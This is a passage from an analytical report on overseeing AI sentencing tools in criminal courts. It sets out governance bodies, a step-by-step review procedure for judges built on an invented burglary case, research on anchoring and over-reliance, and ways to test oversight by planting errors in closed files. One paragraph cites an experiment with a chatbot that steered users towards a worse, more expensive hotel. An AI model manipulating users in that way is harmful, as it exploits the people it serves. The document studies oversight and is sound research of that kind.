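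This arrangement has two gaps for anyone who wants to copy it. First, the division's approval means that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task, so a judge would be wrong to take approval as a sign that the tool is good at sentencing. Second, the committee's members serve intermittently, as their ordinary duties allow. They can write a sound policy that way, but they cannot suspend a faulty tool at short notice. A court would need at least one permanent official with the power to suspend a tool, and a deputy for when that official is away.

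A standing body can also rule out a use altogether. *La transformation numérique de la justice* (2025) describes a report on AI in the courts that called for dedicated governance, including a monitoring committee, but rejected any use of AI as a decision aid. The aim was to preserve the judge's full role and avoid dependence on the tool. The report also warned that language models might give too much weight to first-instance decisions, because there are so many of them, and too little to rarer leading judgments. One judge could refuse to use a tool for that reason, while a body with the necessary authority could withdraw it from every courtroom.

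Timing limits what such a body can achieve. Baum and Laux distinguish three types of oversight: correction during a decision, periodic review that affects later decisions, and limits that people set in advance and revise with experience. To help the robber being sentenced today, the body would have to review the output before the judge relies on it.

### The pattern and the person

Some problems are visible only across many cases. Suppose a tool recommends a suspended prison term for 200 defendants from one district of a city and 200 from another. Judges refuse the recommendation in 60 cases from the first district (30%) and 30 from the second (15%). The difference is about 3.7 times its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it. But a judge who handled ten defendants from each district might have refused three from the first and one or two from the second, and would have no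 reason to notice a pattern.

The pattern does not show which refusals were wrong, or that any were. Perhaps more defendants from the first district had broken the conditions of earlier suspended sentences. The standing body would have to check the files before drawing a conclusion, and even the files may omit the reason for a sentence. At the robber's hearing, for example, the victim might mention that the robber's sister had brought back the money in cash. The judge believes this and imposes four years instead of the five the tool suggested, but no document records what the victim said. Someone who compares only the suggestion with the sentence would see an unexplained departure, although weighing what people say at a hearing is part of a judge's job.

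This is the best basis for dividing the work. The judge should decide the sentence, assess what she learns about the defendant, and state in her reasons any decisive fact missing from the file. The standing body should choose and test the tool, suspend it when necessary, watch for patterns, and tell judges about the tool's known weaknesses. A second reader is most useful when a long file makes omissions likely and the judge has no time to search for them.

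The parts also have to inform one another. Suppose a judge finds that a summary has left out a repayment to the victim, and reports it. If she handles only ten cases involving restitution a year and the tool omits 6% of repayments, she will on average see fewer than one omission a year and may well take it for an accident. The standing body, which might not have looked without her report, examines 500 such cases and finds 30 omissions, 27 of them in files where the proof was a scanned bank statement. It can then stop the use of summaries for files with scanned evidence and warn judges whose pending cases include such files, so that her discovery helps more than one defendant.

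### Keeping the body out of the sentence

A body that watches hundreds of cases could put pressure on the judges who decide them. If it published each judge's rate of agreement with the tool, judges who hoped for promotion might start to follow suggestions they thought wrong. A body worried about automation bias might equally expect judges to override at least one suggestion in ten, which would give a judge who had agreed with 30 sound suggestions in a row a reason to reject the next one. In both cases, a statistic about the judge could affect a defendant's sentence.

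The AI Act does not fully resolve this objection. Article 74(8) protects judicial independence from the authorities that enforce the Act, but the court's own oversight body is not one of them. Protection from that body has to come from national law and the court's rules for setting it up.

The most important rule would give the oversight body power over the tool but not over sentencing. The body could withdraw the tool from everyone, but it could not tell a judge to use or ignore it in a particular case, or question her about a case that is still open. It could notify her that the tool's summaries tend to omit payments shown in scanned statements. Like a warning that a laboratory has contaminated its samples, such a notice would inform her about the evidence and leave the decision to her. The rule would also prohibit any target for how often judges agree or disagree with the tool.

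The oversight body could include judges elected by their colleagues for fixed terms, alongside a statistician and a defence lawyer. These judges would have less to fear from a ministry than members it could dismiss. ICTRecht's *One AI Act, Multiple Supervisory Authorities* reports that the Dutch proposal for enforcing the AI Act includes certain actors within the administration of justice among the supervisors. Keeping supervision inside the judiciary reduces government interference, but not interference by a court president who controls colleagues' careers. Anyone who decides promotions, discipline or case allocation should therefore neither sit on the body nor receive figures about individual judges.

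Each judge could see her own record, while the oversight body would see only coded names. If the coded data suggested that one judge regularly refused leniency to a particular group, the body could not confront her directly because it would not know who she was. It could ask an independent keeper of the code to send her the figures in confidence, and leave the appeal courts to correct any wrong sentence. In a small court where only one judge hears robbery cases, a code would not hide that judge's identity, so the body would have to combine data from several courts before looking for patterns.

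## Overseeing the tool in a single case

An oversight body can withdraw a faulty tool, but it will rarely see the output in a particular case before the judge passes sentence. The judge therefore needs a way to find errors in that output while she can still correct them. The AI Act requires that she be able to disregard or override the output, but it does not specify how she should examine it. The procedure below is not an official protocol but draws on the law and on experiments on how people use AI advice.

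1. Decide whether to use the tool in this case at all.
2. Check the facts and documents that go into it.
3. After the hearing, write down a provisional sentence with reasons.
4. Open the tool's output.
5. Check its law, facts and omissions against the file.
6. Look for reasons why it might be wrong.
7. Decide the sentence.
8. Record why the sentence follows the output or departs from it.

In an invented burglary case, a man broke into a house at night, took jewellery and a laptop, and pleaded guilty. The file has 120 pages. His record shows a burglary from three years ago and a much older theft. The theft is spent, which in this example means a court can no longer lawfully hold it against him. Page 74, in the probation report, records that he looks after his disabled father, and page 31, in the householder's statement, records that she was asleep upstairs. The tool, built on a general model,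 processes the file and suggests a sentence with reasons.

### Before the tool runs

The judge can leave the tool out of any case. A long file is a good reason to use it, because the tool may find a fact she has overlooked. She has good reason not to use it if the sentence depends mainly on something she saw at the hearing, such as whether the defendant's remorse seemed genuine, or if the court has warned that the tool handles this type of case badly. She should also avoid using it if she won't have time to check the output, since an unchecked suggestion can still influence her.

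A judge who is completely free to choose when to use the tool might consult it only about defendants she already distrusts, and selective adherence would then begin before she had seen any advice. A court can reduce this risk by suggesting criteria for this choice in advance, such as the length of the file. The burglary file is long enough that the judge could plausibly overlook a fact, so she decides to use the tool.

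Either the judge or a clerk can check what goes into the tool. A clerk can compare the uploaded documents with the court's index, which takes none of the judge's time. But the clerk may not know which entries matter most for the sentence, so the judge should check those herself, especially the offence, the defendant's identity and the previous convictions. In the burglary case, all the right documents are uploaded, but the tool will misread them later, so the later checks are still needed. If the tool were a risk score with a box for the number of previous convictions, she could catch the spent theft at this stage, because a clerk copying from the record would probably count it and enter "2".

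### Judge first or tool first

Public authorities usually show an official the tool's assessment first and ask them to confirm or change it. This is quick and lets the official read the file with the tool's findings in mind, but it does not require them to form their own assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of RisCanvi, which classifies prisoners in Catalonia by their risk of reoffending. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. Such agreement does not prove that officials relied too much on the tool.

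Older experiments gave mixed results on whether it matters if people see a risk score before or after making their own prediction. In Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), people who estimated a defendant's risk both before and after seeing a score were the most accurate. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked people to predict rearrest and showed them the score either at the start or after their own prediction. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Fogliato et al. concluded that the results were similar in both orders.

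Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system. In the last case, the system always contradicted the statements. Of the participants who judged that case before seeing the system's assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. Once the first group had also seen the wrong assessment, both groups could confirm or change their answers. After that, 43.2% of the first group were right, which was not clearly better than 34.2% of the second. A second experiment with 260 people also found that people were more accurate when they judged first, and that the wrong advice then erased the gain.

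The newest experiment is more encouraging. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, to see the advice first, or to work without AI. They answered questions about 12 classroom situations, and half of the AI's recommendations were deliberately misleading. An answer counted as correct only if both the teaching plan and the reason for it matched the experts' choice.

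When the advice was misleading, participants who had judged first gave correct final answers 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who had seen the advice first. They copied the misleading advice in full 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the advice-first group. When the advice was good, the two groups did about equally well (65.2% and 66.2%), though the study was too small to rule out a modest disadvantage from judging first.

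The benefit persisted in Yan's experiment but disappeared in Agudo and colleagues', possibly because the trainee teachers had to commit to a reason as well as an answer, whereas the Spanish participants only rated the probability of guilt. Neither study tested this explanation, and neither involved judges. Still, it is a reason for judges to write down the grounds for a provisional sentence as well as its length.

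Judging first also has a drawback, because people who have made up their minds resist good advice as well as bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to predicting rearrest. People kept their first answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed with it, but adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it rightly disagreed.

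That stubbornness protects the burglar if the tool wrongly suggests a longer sentence, but it could add six months to his time in prison if the tool correctly points out a reason for 12 months. Judging first still seems the better default for sentencing, because the judge must be able to justify the sentence herself, and she can reduce the risk of dismissing good advice by taking the later checks seriously.

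The judge must write her provisional sentence after the hearing, so that she does not commit herself before the defendant has spoken. She must base it on the file, not on an AI-generated summary. In the burglary case, she writes: "18 months. Night-time burglary of a home, valuable goods. One burglary three years ago; the older theft is spent. Cares for his disabled father (p. 74). Guilty plea." She has overlooked the line on page 31. Such a note may reveal deliberations that national law keeps secret, so the court must decide beforehand who may read it.

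### A figure, a range or only the facts

The judge now opens the output, which shows a suggested sentence of 30 months and the reasons for it: a night-time burglary, valuable goods, two previous convictions, a householder asleep upstairs and a guilty plea.

A single figure is easy to compare with the judge's provisional sentence, and a gap of 12 months shows her that something needs explaining. But the figure also acts as an anchor. A meta-analysis quoted on Palo Alto University's *anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* page found large anchoring effects in legal decisions, but also signs that studies finding no effect may have gone unpublished. A range, such as 24 to 36 months, makes it clearer that reasonable sentences differ. However, either end of the range could also act as an anchor, and a wide range would hardly help her notice an error. None of the experiments described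 here compared a figure with a range, so the choice between them relies on reasoning rather than direct experimental evidence.

Better evidence supports a display without a recommendation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to somebody in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

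For the burglary, a flag might read "householder at home, page 31". This would alert the judge to the fact she overlooked without proposing a number of months, but it would not show her whether 18 months is unusually lenient for such a case. A tool could do both by showing the flags first, letting her revise the provisional sentence, and only then showing the figure.

The provider must also choose whether to show the tool's reasons. Without them, the judge would see only "30 months" and could not tell that the figure took account of a spent conviction. But reasons can persuade people who should be sceptical. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites a study in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers.

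Some designers have tried showing people the tool's reasons without its recommendation, so that they have to reach their own conclusion. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that these reasons still explain only the machine's decision. In the burglary case, the judge would see the reasons for 30 months but not those for 18. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* adds that this design mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. A plain list of facts with page numbers is probably the most useful format for a judge.

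### Checking the output against the file

The judge could check every statement in the output or only those that might change the sentence. A complete check is safer and might reveal a fault that matters in another case. But it takes time she could spend on the convictions and personal circumstances, where an error could mean months in prison. If time is short, she should begin with the statutory range and any rule that excludes a fact, then check the facts that weigh most, and finally look for what is missing.

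The judge can find omissions by comparing her provisional reasons with the tool's list. The table illustrates what this comparison would probably reveal in the burglary case, but it does not report an experiment.

| Fact in the file | Judge's provisional reasons | Tool's output | With a provisional sentence | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The older theft is spent | Leave it out | Counts it against him | The lists differ, so she checks the date | She finds two convictions on the record and may think the tool is right |
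| He cares for his disabled father | Count it in his favour | Omits it | She notices the gap | Nothing on the screen prompts her to look |
| The householder was asleep upstairs | Omit it | Counts it against him | She checks page 31 and adds the fact | She checks page 31 and accepts the fact |

Without the provisional sentence, a careful judge might still catch the spent theft conviction by working out the dates. She would be much less likely to remember the father, unless the defence lawyer had stressed him at the hearing. She might then settle on a sentence near 30 months and believe she had checked it, because every fact she looked up was in the file.

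Comparing lists cannot reveal a fact that both the judge and the tool have missed. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested a design with a similar weakness. Its 86 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and in one condition they saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, participants had already made the same mistake, so they received no warning. Overall, they were about as accurate as when they saw the AI's answer from the start. If the tool had also suggested 18 months for the burglary, the judge should still have checked its reasons, since agreement could mean that both had overlooked the householder.

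### A forced pause or free access

Before deciding, the judge looks for reasons the output might be wrong. The software could force her to do this, for example by making her wait or write an answer before she can continue. Or it could let her consult the output freely and leave it to her to think critically.

The case for forcing rests largely on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which compared three designs that made people think before accepting AI advice about food with two ordinary displays of explanations. In an experiment with 199 people, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, with a larger benefit for people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also made people less likely to follow correct advice. *An Experimental Comparison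 of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also reports that people often found the designs that most reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. A judge who resents such a step will probably look for a way around it.

Two newer studies give further reason for caution. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to steer their choices, for example towards a worse and more expensive hotel. Without protection, they followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time. A short warning at the moment of the attempt reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to reply to the warning in writing, the rate was 63.0%, not clearly different from either of the other two. The experiment tested deliberate manipulation and had only about 30 people in each group, so it does not show that writing is harmful, but it does not support the idea that more effort always brings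 more protection. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies.

In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 people could choose when to see the AI's answer. They asked for it in 26.5% of cases and then followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, presumably because they had asked when they were unsure. Overall accuracy did not change. A judge who opened the tool only in doubtful cases might likewise rely on it when she was least able to spot its errors.

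The evidence that simply making people wait reduces the influence of AI advice is also weak. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, a critique of research on the subject, Collins notes that an experiment on extra time reports only one statistical test of this effect, that the result barely reaches significance, and that the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

The most reasonable arrangement seems to be one firm rule and one light prompt. The software hides the output until the judge has saved her provisional sentence. Later it shows a single question, such as "What in the file speaks against this figure?", and a brief answer is enough. The prompt should appear whether or not she agrees with the tool. In the burglary case, the question leads her back to the father on page 74, and she realises for the first time that 30 months would keep the son away for up to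 a year longer than she had intended.

### From 18 months to 24

The judge now gives the spent theft no weight, keeps the allowance for the father, and adds six months because the householder was at home. She imposes 24 months. The weight of advice is (24 − 18) ÷ (30 − 18) = 0.5, so she has moved halfway towards the tool's suggestion.

She would also have reached 24 months, and the same weight of 0.5, if she had simply split the difference. Agudo and colleagues' first experiment shows that this danger is real. Of the 150 participants, who could confirm or change a wrong assessment, only 25 adopted it and 58 gave the right answer. The other 67 must have chosen the middle of the three options, a "medium" probability of guilt, although the statements pointed clearly one way, so the advice influenced them even though they did not adopt it.

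The judge can test her decision by trying to explain the extra six months without mentioning the tool. If she would have added them after finding page 31 herself, the increase is sound. If her only explanation is that 18 months seemed low beside the tool's 30, she should go back to 18 and add what the new fact justifies. Even an honest judge may find this hard, because she cannot know whether she would have added only three months if the tool had suggested 24. Showing the flags before the figure would help, since she could decide on the increase before seeing any number.

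Berger and colleagues propose another option, in which a person and an AI judge independently and a second person decides if they differ. Across their ten datasets, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The second person agreed with a correct AI 71% of the time but rejected an incorrect one only 47% of the time, whereas people defending their own first answer rejected an incorrect AI 80% of the time.

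That trade-off is worrying when the error could be a longer prison term. The method also works better for questions with two possible answers, such as whether to suspend a sentence, than for questions about length. A colleague who thought 22 months was right would not settle a disagreement between 18 and 30. In most cases, the judge should therefore decide alone. If she cannot explain a large gap, she should consult a colleague where national law allows it.

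Finally, she records what she did with the output, including where she followed it, so that any wrong suggestion she accepted can be found later. In this case, three sentences are enough: "I followed the output on the householder's presence (p. 31) and added six months. I did not follow it on the theft, which is spent. I did not follow it on personal circumstances, because it omits the care of his father (p. 74)." This note supplements the reasons in the judgment, which must justify the 24 months on their own. It is useful to the court even if the parties never see it.

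### How the procedure fails

The provisional sentence loses its value if the judge enters it after seeing the tool's suggestion. Suppose she sees the suggestion of 30 months on a colleague's screen, types 29 as her provisional sentence and then imposes 30. It will look as if two independent assessments almost coincided, when there was only one. Locking the output until she enters a provisional sentence makes this harder but does not prevent it, because she can type any number to unlock it. A figure without reasons is especially easy to invent, which is another reason to require a few words about the defendant.

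Giving reasons can also become a formality. A judge could write "I have considered the output and find it consistent with the file" in every case. The form could require a page number and at least one fact specific to the defendant, though judges under pressure may develop stock phrases for that too. If the tool is a general-purpose model, it could also draft the judge's explanation for agreeing with it, so the court should switch off drafting for that field.

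Lack of time does the most damage because it affects steps that the form does not record. A hurried judge will still fill in the provisional sentence and the final note, but she can skip page 74 without anyone noticing. A completed form is therefore weak evidence of oversight in a single case, and a court has to test separately how well its judges detect errors.

### What it costs in minutes

No study seems to have timed this procedure, so these figures are assumptions. A judge who has read the file might spend 18 more minutes on a case with the tool than without it: one minute deciding whether to use the tool, two checking the entries, four writing the provisional sentence and reasons, one reading the output, six checking it, two looking for reasons against it, and two recording the result.

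A judge who passes 12 sentences in a six-hour day spends 30 minutes on each. If each took 48 minutes, the judge could pass only seven or eight. A court that passes 1,200 sentences a year would need another 360 hours, or 60 six-hour days. A tool that only suggests a sentence saves no time to offset this. A tool that also drafts the judgment would have to save more than 18 minutes per case for the court to save time overall.

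The assumption that the judge has read the file matters more than any individual figure. At a page a minute, the burglary file takes two hours to read. In a court where judges normally rely on summaries, the procedure would also add those two hours, because a judge who hadn't read the file could not write an independent provisional sentence. The extra two hours would reflect how little time the court had previously allowed for sentencing.

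Using the tool selectively would reduce the burden. If judges spent one minute on the first step in every case and used the tool in only a quarter of them, the 1,200 sentences would take an additional 105 hours a year, or 17.5 days. If a court cannot spare that time, its judges can still sentence without the tool.

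## Testing whether the oversight works

A judge using an AI tool may spend 18 extra minutes on a case and still miss the tool's errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes ways to test whether oversight works, ranging from checklists to experiments.

### From checklists to experiments

An auditor with a checklist verifies that the parts of an oversight arrangement exist. Langer and colleagues give sample items, such as whether the overseer knows that people tend to trust AI too much, has had adequate training and has a stop button. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) breaks Article 14 down further, into questions such as who is responsible for oversight and at which stages it takes place. A court could probably answer most of these questions from its own documents in a day.

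If nobody can stop the tool, the court can conclude that its oversight is inadequate without running an experiment. Passing every item on a checklist is much weaker evidence that the oversight works. *From Process to Evidence* recounts *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but a lawyer still filed documents containing AI fabrications. That policy would have satisfied a checklist. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) sorts methods of assessing compliance into controls and tests, and it classes the question of whether operators can supervise a system and intervene as a control, but a judge who is able to intervene may still not notice that she should.

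In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. Experiments provide direct evidence of whether oversight is effective, but they require expertise in psychology and experimental methods, and a result from one context may not hold in another. For example, researchers can infer little about how well judges would check a 5,000-page fraud file from how well they check a 120-page burglary file.

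Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by adding an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. For sentencing, that relies too heavily on the checklist, because a well-prepared court will nearly always do well on it. It seems better to use the checklist to rule out bad arrangements and to require an experiment before approving the rest. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications that an organisation thinks up afterwards. The court therefore has to define what counts as an error before the test begins.

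### Errors that a court can check

One judge might sentence a burglar to 20 months and another to 24 without either being wrong. A test that treated one of these sentences as correct would only measure how closely judges agree with whoever chose it. But many faults in a tool's output can be identified without deciding which sentence is correct. For testing purposes, a material error is a fault that could change the sentence and that someone can verify against the statute, the case file or a second run of the tool. The table gives four kinds of material error, with invented examples from a burglary case.

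| Material error | Example | How to verify it | Can a judge see it in one case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong range | The output gives a maximum of ten years, but the statute sets eight | Read the statute | Yes |
| Wrong fact | It counts two previous convictions, but one belongs to another man | Check the criminal record | Yes |
| Missed factor | It omits that the burglar cares for his disabled father | Read the file | Only if she knows the file |
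| Result depends on a protected trait | It suggests 30 months for a foreign national and 26 for a citizen | Run the same file again with only the nationality changed | No |

Missed factors are the most open to dispute, because whether caring for a parent should reduce a sentence is a legal question. Before the test, several judges who will not take it should decide independently which facts a court would have to consider, and the court should drop from the test any fact on which they disagree. A judge who notices that the defendant cares for a parent but gives this no weight has still caught the omission, because the test measures whether she considered the fact and leaves its weight to her.

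A general model's suggestion may vary even when nothing in the file changes, so a tester who changes a protected trait has to run each version many times and compare the averages. The tester should not vary traits that the law makes relevant, such as youth. This check tests the tool and not the judge's oversight of it, because she sees only one version of the file. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that alerts overseers to possibly unfair outputs, and a court that used one could test whether judges act on its alerts.

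The definition deliberately leaves out poor judgement. If a tool has every fact right but suggests 30 months where most judges would impose 20, it has made no material error, although a judge who follows it may pass too harsh a sentence.

### Two courts with the same override rate

Software can easily record how often judges override a tool, but that rate alone does not show whether oversight works. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the tool's recommendations in 95% of cases. Such a figure can reflect either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer, as *From Process to Evidence* points out about acceptance rates in general.

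A lower rate of agreement can be just as misleading. According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, Dutch probation officers agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024. The tool chose the correct category for general reoffending in a similar share of simulated cases, 79%. These similar figures are no evidence that the officers accepted the right results and rejected the wrong ones. The simulations covered possible combinations of inputs, not the officers' actual cases, and officers had little chance of spotting the defects, one of which was a swap of the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners.

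Suppose that in each of two courts, a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 80 contain a material error, and judges override 60.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 30 | 70 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 10 | 50 |
| Final errors if every rejected sound output becomes an error | 40 | 120 |

Both courts have an override rate of 6%. Without review there would be 80 errors. Judges in court A reduce that to 40, while those in court B raise it to 120. Court B's judges do little better than chance at finding errors, since overriding 60 outputs at random would catch about five of the wrong ones.

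The last row assumes that overriding a wrong output always corrects it and that rejecting a sound one always does harm. The second assumption is severe, because a judge who rejects a sound suggestion of 24 months may impose an equally defensible 22. If only a share q of the rejected sound outputs become errors, then:

final errors = wrong outputs followed + q × sound outputs rejected

For court B this is 70 + 50q, so review reduces errors only if q is below 0.2. Court A ends up with 30 to 40 errors whatever the value of q.

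A court therefore needs to know two rates. Court A's judges override 62.5% of wrong outputs and 1.1% of sound ones, while court B's override 12.5% and 5.4%. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight in terms of signal detection, a theory that separates people's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to raise an alarm. Its standard measure of that ability is:

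d′ = z(share of wrong outputs overridden) − z(share of sound outputs overridden)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means judges cannot tell wrong outputs from sound ones. Court A's d′ is about 2.6 and court B's is about 0.5. If court B told its judges to override more often, both shares would rise and d′ might not change.

A real court cannot fill in this table from its records, because nobody knows which 80 outputs were wrong. Known errors are a poor substitute for this information. Johnson (2026), in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, describes four criminal cases containing errors that came from AI, and reports that a California appeals court will have a judge look into the causes. Those cases do not show how many other errors people caught in time or how many nobody has noticed.

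### Planting errors in closed files

Testers can insert errors deliberately, so that they know which ones the human overseer should catch. Airports already use this method to keep security staff alert. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they caught each one.

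Courts should not copy the airports by planting errors in live cases. A fictional weapon delays a passenger by a few minutes at most, but a fictional conviction could add months to a sentence if the judge missed it and the software failed to remove it. Even if the software revealed the error a minute later, the judge would already have seen a suggested sentence partly based on it, and that number could anchor the judge's decision.

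This leaves mock files and files from closed cases. A mock file lets the tester control every fact and exposes nobody's personal data, but it tends to be shorter and tidier than a real one. *From Process to Evidence* notes that results on clean text do not carry over to a 500-page scanned record. Closed files keep the bad scans and contradictory statements, but the court needs a legal basis for reusing them and should change the names. It should also take them from another court, so that no judge recognises a case and remembers how it ended.

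A reasonable test might use 60 case files. In 20 of them, the tool's output contains one planted error: a wrong sentencing range in seven files, a wrong fact in seven and a missed factor in six. The outputs in the other 40 are sound. Judges use their normal software and procedure, with no more time per file than usual.

A test of oversight needs sound outputs as well as planted errors, because a judge who rejected everything would catch every error. AI checkers can also flag too much. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether AI could detect false citations by injecting errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that about six in ten of its alarms were false.

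The tester must also decide what counts as catching an error. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tested AI models acting as judges in cases where counsel's material contained a planted error. The models adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, below the study's preset 20% threshold for a substantive failure. But they explicitly corrected it in only 9% of rulings, or 25% when the prompt reminded them of their obligation. These figures do not predict how human judges would perform, but a human judge who imposes a reasonable sentence may likewise have spotted the false conviction or never have read that line. The tester should therefore count an error as caught only if the judge's changes or notes address it.

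Some judges should sentence the same files without the tool, so that the court learns whether judges make more or fewer errors with it. If unaided judges made 60 material errors in 1,000 cases, court A's 40 would be an improvement, and court B's 120 would be a strong reason to stop using the tool.

Comparing groups of judges also lets a tester measure how the tool affects sentences even though no single sentence is correct. Suppose the tester randomly gives half the judges a summary that omits the burglar's father and the other half a complete one. If the first group imposes 24 months on average and the second 20, and there are enough judges to rule out chance, the omission added four months. Randomly assigning judges to work with or without the tool would likewise show whether a harsh but factually correct suggestion lengthens sentences.

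### What 15 out of 20 means

If the judges catch 15 of the 20 planted errors, their detection rate is 75%, but luck strongly affects a result based on so few errors. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from about 53% to 89%. If the court repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The court can therefore conclude that its judges probably catch more than half of such errors under test conditions, but not whether they meet a standard of 80%. In a court where 80 of 1,000 outputs contain a material error, judges with a detection rate within this interval would miss between about 9 and 38 of those errors. If the judges caught 150 of 200 errors in the test, the rate would still be 75%, but the interval would narrow to between about 69% and 80%.

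The calculation assumes that catching or missing one error doesn't affect the chance of catching another. If one judge reviewed all the files, the result would mostly reflect that judge's performance. Spreading the 20 errors over 20 judges would give a better measure of the court. The total can also hide a serious weakness. Judges who caught all 14 wrong ranges and wrong facts but only one of the six missed factors would also score 15 out of 20. That result should alarm a court that uses the tool mainly to summarise files, so the tester should report each kind of error separately.

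Judges probably catch a smaller share of errors in daily work than in the test. In the test, they know they are being tested, and a third of the files contain an error, whereas a good tool might make an error in one file in 50. According to the EDPS, it is well documented that people become less vigilant when failures are rare. To match real conditions more closely, the court could give each judge one test file a week for several months, with errors in only a few of them. This would take longer, but it would test whether judges still look for errors after a long run of sound outputs.

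### Groups, judges and new versions

A tool's overall error rate can hide errors that affect particular groups of defendants. OxRec underestimated the risk for defendants with drug problems, because a wrong number in its formula gave those problems too little weight, and for defendants with a serious mental illness, because officers had no way to enter it. The court should compare the tool's errors between groups, and also how often judges catch them, since judges might correct an overly harsh suggestion more readily for one group than for another.

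Comparing rates between groups is unreliable when the numbers are small. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a recruitment tool that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which would signal unfairness under the provider's standard, but the difference is only one person. The paper also raises the question of whether the provider's interpretation of fairness binds the deployer's overseers. A court has good reason to set its own standard, because a company that sells the tool has an interest in a lenient one.

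Results for individual judges are even less certain. If a judge catches three of five planted errors, the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from about 23% to 88%, so their oversight could be poor or excellent. Such a result can give the judge useful feedback, but it cannot support a ranking of judges. The court would learn more from comparing conditions it controls, such as long and short case lists.

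The court needs to repeat the test because judges' habits change as they get used to a tool. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to test, but mention system updates and changes of staff as possible occasions. After its experience with OxRec, the Dutch inspectorate recommended verifying the software whenever it changes and validating the algorithms periodically. A court could run reference cases through every new version, and repeat the test with judges if that version makes different errors or presents its output differently. A change in the law is also a reason to retest, because an unchanged tool may still give the old statutory maximum.

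Planted errors show how well judges detect faults, but not how many faults the tool produces. Whoever runs the tests can estimate that number by checking a random sample of outputs from closed cases against the case files. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups and closer scrutiny where the risk is higher. In a criminal court, closer scrutiny would mean checking more of the cases that ended in a prison sentence.

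### When to suspend the tool

Before a court sees any test results, it should decide which ones would lead it to suspend the tool. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid told the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. They began making improvements, but did not pause OxRec until the report came out in February 2026. At the usual rate of about 43,500 assessments a year, officers would have used the tool about 25,000 times in those months. The organisations also told the inspectorate that a pause would seriously disrupt their work. An organisation that depends on a tool has a reason to delay suspending it, and a threshold set in advance makes that delay harder to justify.

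Some findings justify suspension without any statistics. If the tool gives the wrong maximum sentence for burglary because it uses an outdated statute, it will probably repeat the mistake in the next burglary case. The court should stop using it for burglary at once and check the pending cases, whatever the detection rate. It should suspend the tool entirely if judges who use it make more material errors than judges who don't.

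The court has to decide what to do when the detection rate is uncertain. Suppose it requires judges to catch at least 60% of planted errors, and they catch 15 of 20. The interval of 53% to 89% includes 60%, so the test doesn't show whether judges meet the requirement. The court could keep using the tool until a test shows that they fall short, or refuse to use it until a test shows that they meet the requirement. The second rule suits sentencing better, because judges can work without the tool while the court gathers more evidence, and the defendant would otherwise bear the risk. However, it requires larger tests. Catching 150 of 200 errors would pass, but a small court would have to pool its test with those of other courts to reach that number.

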